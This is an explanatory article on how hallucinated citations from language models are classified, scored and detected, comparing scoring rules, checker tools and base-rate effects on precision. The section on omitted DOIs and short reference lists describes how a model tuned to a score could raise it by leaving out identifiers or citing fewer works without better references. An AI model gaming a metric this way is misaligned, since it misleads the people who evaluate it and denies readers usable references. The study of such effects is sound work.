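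GPTZero instead classifies errors by whether a person would plausibly have made them. Its definition treats invented details, combinations of several sources and paraphrased titles as signs of a language model, but not obvious misspellings, dead links or missing page numbers. The company's own examples show that this test is hard to apply. The definition also lists dropped authors as a sign of a language model, but an accompanying table classifies a reference with a missing author as merely flawed.

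People can also produce combinations that look artificial. The "DeepFM" reference combines one paper's title with another's authors, year and conference. Someone could create it by copying the BibTeX entry for Kingma and Ba's paper and changing only the title. A language model could also produce it, and a reader can't tell from the reference which happened.

Grounded AI had two models generate 20,000 synthetic papers and recorded the most common reference errors. This shows which errors models make, but a checker also needs data on how often people make them, because an error is strong evidence that a model generated the reference only if models make that error much more often than people do.

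Manual checking leaves some cases undecided. *Nature* and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious. They found at least one reference to an apparently non-existent work in 65 publications. The references in 22 others led to real publications. The remaining 13 were unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages or contained mismatches that might have been human error.

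A checker can report two things separately instead of assigning one label: which real work, if any, the reference most likely came from, and whether the title or author list contains anything that no version of that work supports. A reference with missing authors, small misspellings or wrong page numbers would be classed as erroneous, and one with an added author or a whole title from another paper would be classed as chimeric.

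On this basis, the constructed reference is chimeric because it includes an invented author, Chen, and its likely source is Walters and Wilder's article. An editor would know about the invented author and that the manuscript's authors can repair the reference. The method still requires judgment about paraphrased titles, since one changed word is a small error but a complete rewording may leave no identifiable source.

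### What a label can't show about cause or intent

GPTZero looks for "vibe citations", which it defines as citations that probably resulted from generative AI, so applying the label means drawing a conclusion about the cause. "Erroneous" and "chimeric" describe only how a reference differs from the records, and the same differences can have several causes.

A model may have introduced errors into a reference to a paper that the author had read. In a statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), NeurIPS said that authors may have given a model a partial description of a citation and asked for a formatted reference. Naddaf and Quill add that a model may change titles and DOIs while formatting a list, without the author noticing. The publisher Springer Nature told them that some authors had traced the problem to a step such as using a translation tool, but that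 such references more often reflect wider problems with a paper.

Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper that cited Cabanac, told *Nature* that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it entered the draft by accident. The journal corrected the reference to cite Cabanac's preprint. The wording of the reference alone couldn't have established that a model was involved.

Authors also copy references from one another. According to Tay, the GhostCite study surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% pasted BibTeX entries without checking them. An author who does this can publish an invented reference without using a language model. If the same non-existent work appears in two papers, one author may have copied it from the other, or a model may have suggested it to both, as in Spennemann's example. Tay's example of a non-existent paper with citations dated before ChatGPT suggests that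 people can also be the original source of such references.

Ansari found that one reference on GPTZero's list, to a non-existent paper called "Neuralrgb-d", also appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from there and reproduced it. A simpler possibility is that the authors kept an old bibliography, since the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are probably versions of the same work. Both use the name NFL-BA for a method of near-field light bundle adjustment. However, Ansari says that later versions of the preprint corrected the reference.

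Placeholder text such as "Firstname Lastname" doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated, because people also type it into a draft when they plan to fill in the details later. GPTZero notes that one reference with placeholder text, to a driving benchmark called "Drivlme", may refer to a real article from 2024.

A group of references can support a conclusion about AI that a single reference can't. The computing education audit covered papers from 2021 onwards but found verified hallucinations only in papers from 2025 and 2026, which fits the spread of language models. Other causes may have contributed, as with the biomedical audit, and the pattern doesn't show how any particular reference arose.

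Intent is even harder to infer from what a checker can measure. Ansari calls the combinations of faults "deception strategies", but acknowledges that the data can't distinguish fraud from carelessness or an honest mistake. Li and colleagues likewise warn against treating bibliographic errors as evidence of intentional misconduct. Naddaf and Quill report that research ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik propose treating non-existent references as misconduct when they serve as data, for instance in a literature review. An editor would have to read the paper to apply the proposed test, because it depends on how the paper uses the reference.

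## How partial fabrications are scored

Once a checker or a person has classified the references, the results are usually reported as one percentage for a model or a document. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that published fabrication rates for language models range from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the researchers obtained the references. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. In the example below, four rules give the same references problem rates between 22% and 78%.

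### Rules in use

The simplest rule counts a reference as valid if the work exists. Scorers usually check this with a title search, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes.

Walters and Wilder first used their title-and-author test to separate fabricated works from real ones. They then checked the references to real works for substantive errors, such as a wrong name, date or page number, and recorded formatting faults separately. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

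| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited works | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Substantive errors, share of real works | 43% | 24% |
| Real and free of substantive errors, share of all cited works | 26% | 62% |

For GPT-3.5, the 43% is a share of the real works only, so adding it to the 55% would overstate the combined problem rate, which is 74%.

Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still distinguish fabricated references from inaccurate ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* sorts references into verifiable, inaccurate and hallucinated, and counts only the last group in its hallucination rate. *AI in conjunctivitis research* counts both fake and inaccurate references in its "hallucination rate". For Walters and Wilder's GPT-4 references, the first method would give a rate of 18% and the second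 38%.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. They asked three chatbots for the trials that 11 reviews of shoulder treatments should include. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. Of the 471 references reported in the abstract, 109 came from the human-written reviews, so the rates are based on the other 362.

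DOIs play no part in this rule. Among the references that passed, only 16% of GPT-3.5's DOIs and 20% of GPT-4's were correct.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* uses the same rule but adds that a reference to a non-existent work always counts as hallucinated. Under the original wording, an invented title could pass if the first author was real and the year matched one of that author's papers.

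*Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2023) uses a much stricter rule, counting a reference as "authentic" only if the authors, title, journal, year, DOI and link are all correct. Of 610 references from GPT-3.5, 62% existed but only 20% were authentic. Another 31% were fabricated and 7% were incomplete.

Wrong identifiers and links account for nearly all the difference between the 62% of references that existed and the 20% that were authentic. Among the 378 that existed, 68% had a wrong link and 54% a wrong DOI, but only 3% had wrong authors and 0.3% a wrong title. Suppadungsuk and colleagues observed that whenever the link was right, everything else was too. The 122 authentic references are therefore exactly those with a correct link, so checking the link alone would have given the same 20%.

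Their definition of "fabricated" is unusually narrow because it requires every element to be invented. Only 2% of the fabricated articles in Walters and Wilder's sample named a journal that doesn't exist, so hardly any would meet that definition if a scorer took it literally.

Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, added a middle category, "partially verifiable", between "verifiable" and "fabricated". Their other labels were "nonspecific guideline" and "no references". Two reviewers independently classified 157 records and agreed on 80.9% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.702 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed on about 30 records, more than the 22 references they finally classed as fabricated. They settled the disagreements by checking the sources again, and coded any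 article they couldn't retrieve as fabricated.

Other studies grade how severe the errors are. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, had two experts score 300 references on intensive care for brain injuries and disease. A score of 0 meant a fully accurate reference, 1 a minor error such as a typo, 2 a major error such as a wrong author, and 3 a complete fabrication. The experts agreed on 95.3% of the references (kappa 0.91). The models answered without search in March 2026.

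| What counts as a problem | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error (1 or more) | 23% | 69% | 73% |
| Major error or fabrication (2 or more) | 10% | 44% | 66% |
| Fabrication (3) | 8% | 27% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 score almost the same when every error counts, but they differ by 23 points on fabrication. Even that difference could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for similarities between references in the same answer.

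The orthodontic audit, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, sorts whole responses into three tiers by what could happen if a clinician acted on them. Unverifiable citations go in the lowest tier because they make advice harder to check without changing the treatment. A misdirected DOI and a wholly invented article could both end up there, so the tiers don't help distinguish a partial fabrication from a complete one.

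### Ten references under four rules

The next table applies four of these rules to ten invented cases, including the constructed reference. The "title and authors" column follows Walters and Wilder, who didn't count wrong links as substantive errors. The "two of three" column includes the scabies study's addition. In each case, the DOI also serves as the link, and any details not mentioned are correct.

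| Reference | Title exists | Title and authors | Two of three | All six correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| No DOI or link | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Wrong page number | pass | error | pass | pass |
| Misdirected DOI | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| First two authors swapped, wrong year | pass | error | fail | fail |
| Constructed reference | pass | error | fail | fail |
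| Real title, all authors invented | pass | fabricated | pass | fail |
| Invented title and DOI, authors and year of a real paper | fail | fabricated | fail | fail |
| Everything invented | fail | fabricated | fail | fail |
| Old report that no database covers | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| **Failed or fabricated, of nine resolved** | **22%** | **33%** | **44%** | **78%** |

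If the second rule also counted substantive errors as problems, its rate would double to 67%. Including the unresolved report changes every rate. With all ten references in the denominator, the lowest rate is 20% if the report counts as sound, and the highest is 80% if it counts as a problem.

The "two of three" rule flags the reference with swapped authors, even though any reader could trace it from its title and DOI, but passes the one that credits a real paper entirely to invented people. Walters and Wilder's rule passes the first and flags the second. Two studies using these different rules could therefore report similar rates while flagging different references.

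The constructed reference is a close call under both rules. Because one of its two authors is wrong, a scorer might decide that it isn't a near-match, which would raise the second rate to 44%. Another scorer might forgive the changed title word, which would leave the year as the only error among the three fields and lower the third rate to 33%. With both changes, the two rules would swap results because of this one reference.

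### What each fault should cost

A pass or fail rule scores a reference with one typo the same as one with five errors. Counting errors avoids this, but an unweighted count also has problems. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) checked seven elements of 2,736 orthopaedics references in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* and gave every error equal weight. PMIDs were wrong in 37% of the references, page numbers in 27% and years in 7%.

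These errors weren't independent. If the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too. An unweighted total would penalize a reference three times for what may be a single mistake, namely confusing two similar papers.

Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, assigned weights to reference errors after consulting two librarians and 23 physicians. An error in the title, journal, authors or DOI adds two points, and an error in the date or link adds one. A reference that isn't relevant to the prompt gets another point, for a maximum of 11. A missing item adds as many points as a wrong one, and errors in volume or page numbers add none.

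Leaving relevance aside, four of the ten references would score as follows:

| Reference | Errors | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Real title, all authors invented | Authors | 2 |
| No DOI or link | DOI, link | 3 |
| Constructed reference | Title, authors, DOI, date, link | 8 |
| Everything invented | All | 10 |

This ranking is hard to defend. A correct reference without a DOI is rated worse than one that credits a paper to people who didn't write it. The constructed reference scores close to the maximum, even though a reader can find its source from the title.

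A wrong author should normally lower the score more than a wrong page number, because it credits the wrong person and an added name is a stronger sign of invention than a changed digit. But the penalty should depend on how much of the author list is wrong. Walters and Wilder found that most author errors in references to real works were minor, such as one author's initials attached to the next. With a flat penalty, an error like this would lower the score as much as a list of invented people. Page numbers should also carry more weight in citation styles that omit the title, because the reader needs them to find the article.

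Averaging severity grades implicitly weights some errors more than others. The average scores in Seifi and Seyfi's study work out to 0.41 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.40 for GPT-5.3 and 1.89 for Grok-4. In these averages, one fabricated reference counts the same as three references with a typo, which few editors would accept. Seifi and Seyfi report medians instead, which avoid this problem but hide much of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V3's median, for example, is 0 even though 8% of its references were fabricated.

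Whether a reference with errors should earn credit when the work can still be found depends on the user. A wrong year matters little to someone looking for something to read if the title leads to the paper. Under Walters and Wilder's rule, three of the nine resolved references have no substantive errors, three have substantive errors and three are fabricated. Full credit for the references with errors gives a score of 67%, half credit gives 50% and no credit gives 33%.

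The credit a reference gets for being recoverable also depends on how thoroughly the scorer searched. The "Mineclip" reference was recoverable only because the citing authors explained what they had meant to cite.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses partial credit to sort references into categories before calculating the final rates. It combines title, author, year and venue scores, with half credit for a year that is off by one. References scoring 0.85 or above count as existing, and those below 0.60 count as fabricated. Those in between are labelled unresolved, a category that deliberately includes both real papers with faulty details and fabrications that resemble real papers. The final rates give every reference in a category the same weight.

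### What to divide by

A scorer can leave unresolved references out, count them as sound, or count them as problems. The choice affects the orthodontic audit's results because many of its database requests failed. The first column below comes from the audit, and the other two are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Search found nothing, share of all citations | Search found nothing, share of completed searches | Found nothing or request failed, share of all citations |
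|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 20.7% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.1% | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3% | 41.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 46.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 68.8% | 77.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are level in the first column, but in the third Gemini falls more than ten points behind DeepSeek and also trails GPT-4o. This is because 43% of the requests for Gemini's citations failed, compared with 33% for DeepSeek's and 31% for GPT-4o's. These failures are unrelated to the quality of the references.

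The audit's headline figure is that 89.8% of the 500 responses contained a hallucination, under a permissive definition that counts every citation the audit couldn't verify. The strict definition counts only citations for which the search finished and found nothing, and gives 74.2%. The difference is 78 responses whose only fault was a citation that the program had failed to check. Neither figure is a reference error rate, because both count responses rather than references and include other unsupported content, such as invented appliances.

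Vague references cause similar trouble. Kang and colleagues' fabrication rates include entries that mention a guideline without enough detail to look it up. Leaving out those entries and the "no references" ones changes the results considerably:

| Model | Fabricated, all entries | Fabricated, specific references only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
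| ChatGPT-4o | 5 of 33 (15%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 4 of 17 (24%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| DeepSeek | 13 of 39 (33%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

OpenEvidence and Gemini-2.5-Pro both score 0%, but OpenEvidence's score is based on 47 references that reviewers could verify, while Gemini's is based on five specific references. Gemini's other entries were 34 vague mentions of guidelines and one answer without references.

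An error rate may also be low because its denominator includes only works already matched to a record. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) reports errors in 3.0% of 7,676 matched entries. It separately lists 23 references to works that don't exist, so the 3.0% isn't comparable with a rate that includes fabrications.

Scores can be averaged over references or over answers. Suppose one answer has nine correct references out of ten, and another has only one reference, which is wrong. Pooling the references gives 9 out of 11, or 82% correct, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 45%. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports both kinds of figure because pooling gives more weight to answers with long reference lists.

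A third option is to count answers in which every reference is correct, which produces much lower numbers. Bernstein and colleagues classed 7% of 2,736 ChatGPT-5 references as fabricated and 49% as fully correct, but only 8% of the answers containing those references had no faulty ones. The 7% includes any reference to a work that PubMed doesn't index, even if the work exists.

Studies can differ even in whether a higher score is better. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tests models on the environmental assessment of products, defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of citations that are correct, so a higher rate is better. The denominator in its formula is all the citations in a response, but in the accompanying text it is only those that reviewers could verify.

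### Omitted DOIs and short reference lists

Tuning a model to a score may raise the score without improving the references. If the score deducts points for wrong DOIs but not for missing ones, the model will do best by omitting them. Readers then lose the quickest way to find the paper, and a checker has one less detail to check. Audits that check only references with identifiers, as the *Lancet* audit did, would skip such references.

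Aljamaan and colleagues' score creates the opposite incentive. A missing DOI and a wrong one both cost two points, so guessing can't make the score worse and may improve it. In general, let *m* be the cost of a missing DOI, *w* the cost of a wrong one and *p* the probability that a guess is right. The expected cost of guessing is (1 − *p*) × *w*, so guessing pays if:

*p* > 1 − *m* ÷ *w*

If the penalty for a missing DOI is half the penalty for a wrong one, guessing improves the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a missing identifier can be a sign of fabrication. In Seifi and Seyfi's study, 54% of the fabricated references had no DOI or PMID, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. A penalty that encourages guessing would remove that sign. However, the sign isn't dependable, because DeepSeek-V3 supplied an identifier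 for all eight of its fabricated references.

Citing fewer references can also improve a score that counts responses with at least one bad reference, because a shorter list has fewer chances to include one. Suppose 15.8% of references are bad and the errors are independent. A response with three references will contain a bad one about 40% of the time, and a response with eleven about 85% of the time. In the orthodontic audit, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 3.0 citations per response and Llama 3.3 gave 10.8, so list length explains part of the gap between their shares of responses with a bad reference.

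A rate per reference removes this effect but still favours a model that cites only a few famous papers. Multiplying the audit's averages by its percentages gives about 1.8 verified citations per response for Claude and 2.4 for Llama. Llama therefore supplied more usable references but also more that the search couldn't find (about 5.3 per response, compared with 0.5 for Claude), and a single rate can't show both.

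The rosacea study has the same imbalance, with 43 references from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 152 from ChatGPT-5.2. Seifi and Seyfi avoided it by requiring exactly ten references per topic from every model. A study that does not fix the number of references should report how many correct ones each model supplied as well as the rate.

A fabrication rate cannot be calculated for a model that gives no references. Bard gave none in Aljamaan and colleagues' test, so they recorded a failure instead of a score of zero, which would have made it the best chatbot in the study.

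### Choosing a score for the purpose

To compare models, researchers should give them the same topics, request the same number of references, and report what share of all references is correct, erroneous, chimeric, fabricated or unresolved. Readers who prefer a stricter or looser rule can then combine the categories themselves. Identifier accuracy should be reported separately because it can otherwise dominate the results, as it did in the nephrology study. References from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, and the margin of error should account for this.

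An author or copy editor correcting a bibliography needs field-level codes such as CiteTracer's and has little use for a total. A strict rule suits this task because every discrepancy needs attention, even a wrong page number that wouldn't matter in a comparison of models. The most useful summary is the number of entries that still need work, with unresolved entries listed separately so that nobody mistakes them for confirmed references.

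No rate is suitable for judging misconduct. Under the proposed test of whether citations serve as data, one non-existent study in a systematic review's dataset could be more serious than a dozen wrong DOIs in an introduction. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that some such cases may be provable misconduct under US federal regulations, which also require that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A count of references with no real source can help an editor decide which papers to examine first. For the constructed reference, the editor would need to ask the manuscript's authors where the name Chen came from and whether anyone had opened the article.

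## How often checkers are right

A checker's recall is the share of problem references it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound references it flags. A checker that flagged every reference would have perfect recall, so recall means little without precision or the false-alarm rate.

### Five tools on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on the 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were problematic. HalRef (Hallucinated Reference Finder) compares titles, authors and years with records from four databases. The percentages below are calculated from Badalova and Mayr's counts.

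| Tool | Problem references flagged, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it also flagged more than half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problem references. Four of the tools were right about half the time when they flagged a reference. HalRef's flags were no more reliable in this test than picking references at random, which would be right 32% of the time. HalRef expects either a BibTeX file or a PDF in the two-column ACL conference format, and unsuitable input may explain part of its result.

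The test included only 33 problem references, so the 95% confidence interval for RefChecker's recall runs from about 85% to over 99%. The true uncertainty is larger, because 26 of the 33 came from a single document, and references in one bibliography tend to share a style and a source of error. The sample is large enough to distinguish RefChecker's recall from HalluCiteChecker's, but not from CheckIfExist's.

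Badalova and Mayr also used "problematic" for anything from an invented work to a wrong DOI or an inconsistent publication status. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so some of its 15 misses may be faults it doesn't check for.

The definition of a flag matters as much. RefChecker flagged 68 of these 104 references, yet Russinovich and colleagues, who built it, usually classed fewer than 1% of the references at a conference as likely hallucinations. That rate would be impossible if RefChecker classed half of all sound references as hallucinated. RefChecker reports errors and warnings about single fields as well as an overall assessment of whether the reference is hallucinated, and Badalova and Mayr include warnings among the results that need a manual check. Badalova and Mayr's 51% is therefore probably the share of sound references that received any error or warning, and the share that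 RefChecker would call fabricated is likely much smaller.

### CiteTracer's results

Li and colleagues' CiteTracer did far better in its developers' own test. It correctly labelled 97.55% of the 2,450 references in BibTeX, and 96.07% of those in PDFs, as "real", "potential" or "hallucinated". It wrongly labelled 3.3% of the sound references in BibTeX, and 6.8% of those in PDFs, as hallucinated. Its accuracy was 97.5% on 1,000 biomedical references that Li and colleagues altered in the same way.

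Each synthetic error in the benchmark changes a single field. This makes the benchmark hard for Hallucinator, which bases its verdict on the title and authors. Of the 1,156 references labelled "hallucinated", 758 had the right title and authors but a wrong venue, year, identifier or minor detail. Hallucinator would pass all 758 even if it worked perfectly. It flagged 283 of the 1,156, or 24%. It also passed at least 115 references with an altered title or author list, possibly because a lenient comparison can overlook one changed word or one missing name.

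In Badalova and Mayr's test, the same tool had a recall of 88%. Its false-alarm rate varied just as much: it was 3% on Li and colleagues' BibTeX references, 17% on their PDFs and 39% on Badalova and Mayr's documents. A checker's results on one kind of bibliography are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

Having only one fault makes single-field errors harder for CiteTracer than real fabrications, which usually have several. But the benchmark was also easy in some respects, because its references came from databases that CiteTracer searches, and Li and colleagues preferred records with the most fields filled in.

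Of the 957 real fabrications that conference chairs had flagged, CiteTracer labelled 929 (97%) as hallucinated. It detected 99% of the 807 from ICLR but only 89% of the 150 from a conference that Li and colleagues don't name. This set contains no valid references, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Any fabrications that the chairs overlooked may be harder to detect.

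General chatbots given the same instructions varied widely in how accurately they checked the synthetic BibTeX references. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 97% of the "hallucinated" references and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 46% of the "hallucinated" references.

### CiteAudit and the two kinds of test set

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their own checker with GPTZero and several language models on 6,475 sound and 2,967 faulty references. They made 2,500 of the faulty ones by altering real BibTeX entries and found the other 467 in manuscripts. They counted a reference as fake if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier disagreed with the evidence, with some tolerance for preprints and name formats. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

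| Checker | Recall, generated set | False alarms, generated set | Recall, real-world set | False alarms, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set, so the first result alone would have overstated how reliable its flags are. The sound references in the real-world set came from manuscripts and were often noisy or incomplete, which may partly explain the difference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a smaller share of sound references in the real-world set than in the generated set. Shi and colleagues also found that the commercial models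 didn't reliably run a search when told to, and that it was unclear where their evidence came from.

They argue that the generated set is a fair stand-in for real errors because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both sets. A chi-square test found no significant difference (p = 0.994), though the rates are closer than two random samples would normally show even if the true rates were equal. The match also covers only faulty references. On sound references, GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% between the sets, so the generated set was a poor guide to how often GPTZero would wrongly flag an honest author's references.

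CiteAudit's own figures have changed since its first version. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that the checker caught all 467 real-world fakes with 100 false alarms. The revised paper reports that it caught 444, with 149 false alarms. The checker also changed between versions. The first used a local Qwen model for all its reasoning, while the revised one uses Gemini 3 Flash for the final judgment.

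### Why most flags can be wrong

In the real-world set, 14% of the references were faulty. Fabrications are about a hundred times rarer in ordinary published papers. İlter's re-audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), found that 0.14% of the references in its survey papers were fabricated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rate of 0.11% to 0.24% for most biomedical journals.

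Suppose a checker detects 95% of fabricated references and raises false alarms on 2% of sound ones. That would be better than any result in the real-world columns above. Applied to 100,000 references of which 0.14% are fabricated, it gives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Sound | 1,997 | 97,863 | 99,860 |
| Total | 2,130 | 97,870 | 100,000 |

Only 133 of the 2,130 flags are right, or about 6%. In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

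precision = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The next table applies the formula to the same checker and four collections:

| Where the references come from | Share that are problems | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| İlter's survey papers | 0.14% | 6% |
| The SSRN preprint server, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate | 1.91% | 48% |
| CiteAudit's real-world set | 13.9% | 88% |
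| Badalova and Mayr's documents | 31.7% | 96% |

Catching more fabrications hardly improves precision when fabrications are rare. If the checker caught all 140 fabrications, precision would rise from 6.2% to 6.6%. For half of its flags to be right at a prevalence of 0.14%, the checker would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.13%, or one sound reference in 750.

In the computing education audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, 30 of 464 candidates were confirmed hallucinations (6.5%), which is close to the calculated figure. The share may have been similar at ICLR 2026. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 references in the submissions for manual checking. If those flags included all 807 ICLR fabrications in Li and colleagues' set, and no other flag was correct, 9% of the flags were right. The two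 counts may not correspond this way, because reviewers found some fabrications themselves.

GPTZero flagged 1.3% of all references in the ICLR scan, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.3% of the sound ones. That false-alarm rate is far below the 47% in CiteAudit's real-world set, presumably because GPTZero reported only its strongest suspicions to the conference.

A checker can reduce false alarms further by requiring several signs of fabrication at once. The *PNAS* audit's precision of 85.8%, which Spider's Web also reports, implies about one false alarm per 134,000 references checked. Such strict rules also miss an unknown number of fabrications.

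### Estimating a rate without judging any reference

Zhao and colleagues measure the share of references that match no known work, then subtract the share that matched nothing before language models came into wide use. This avoids the problem because they don't have to decide which references are fabricated. If 1.2% of a repository's references had no match in 2022 and 1.6% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. Parsing errors and database gaps cause most of the 1.2%, and they cancel out as long as they stay equally common.

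Each unmatched reference from 2025 would then have a 25% chance of being a hallucination. Zhao and colleagues use such probabilities to compare groups of papers, but 25% is too low to justify accusing an author.

Their search for matches has four steps:

1. They look up each title in a local index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matches 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removes entries that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
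3. They extract the remaining titles again and repeat the search, which lowers the figure to 1.54%.
4. They search Google Scholar, and accept a reference if it has a clear match or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 in all four collections, then rose. The steepest increase began in mid-2024.

| Collection | References | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 |
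|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central, 10% sample | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these collections for 2025, assuming the trends continued from August to the end of the year.

The subtraction assumes that without language models the unmatched rate would have stayed the same, but several other changes could have raised it. Databases need time to index new works, so a 2025 paper that cites very recent research may have more unmatched references than a 2021 paper did. Authors may also cite more model releases and software pages, and GPT-4o-mini will fail to remove some of these. The mix of subjects and file formats on arXiv may also have changed.

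Such changes are unlikely to account for the whole increase. The rate rose in all four collections, even though they cover different fields and have references in different formats. On arXiv, it rose most in the subfields whose abstracts show the most signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and papers with stronger signs had more unmatched references. This supports AI use as an explanation but doesn't prove it, because authors who use a language model may differ in other ways from those who don't.

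The method also undercounts fabricated references because it checks only whether the title exists, so a real title with invented authors counts as matched. The constructed reference would probably pass too, since the title search tolerates small differences. The Google Scholar step accepts an invented work once several papers have cited it, and Tay described entries of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched works already listed in Google Scholar as references have become more common since 2024.

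### Checking a flag by hand

Automatic screening is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues paid about four US cents per paper to scan one conference. Most of the work comes afterwards, when people check the flags. If each of the 9,000 ICLR flags took five minutes, checking them all would take 750 hours.

Peer review doesn't replace checking references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and looked at their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

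Ali and Elawady set out a workflow for examiners of student dissertations in October 2026. An examiner can carry it out by hand or give parts of it to a chatbot:

1. **Existence.** Resolve the DOI or link, and search Crossref, DBLP, arXiv, PubMed or Google Scholar for the title, allowing for typing mistakes, missing subtitles and translation. Flag the reference if the identifier is dead or no record fits.
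2. **Consistency.** For works that exist, compare the authors, year, venue, volume and pages with the record, and mark each field as a match, a mismatch or partial.
3. **Support.** For a sample of the remaining references, read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim. This goes beyond checking the reference itself.

The constructed reference would pass the first stage because its DOI resolves and its title nearly matches a real one. The second stage would find the wrong co-author, year and volume. An otherwise correct reference with a damaged DOI would fail the first stage, which is one reason Ali and Elawady send failures to manual review and advise against automatic rejection.

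Ali and Elawady tried the first two stages with two chatbots on 100 references, among which they had planted ten non-existent works and ten real works with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works and several of the corrupted references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine of the ten non-existent works, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 80 sound references the chatbots flagged.

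Someone reviewing a flagged reference should first check the original document, because a parsing error may have caused the flag. If the reference was parsed correctly, the reviewer can check the contents of the journal issue, the named authors' publication lists, and, for books and theses, library catalogues.

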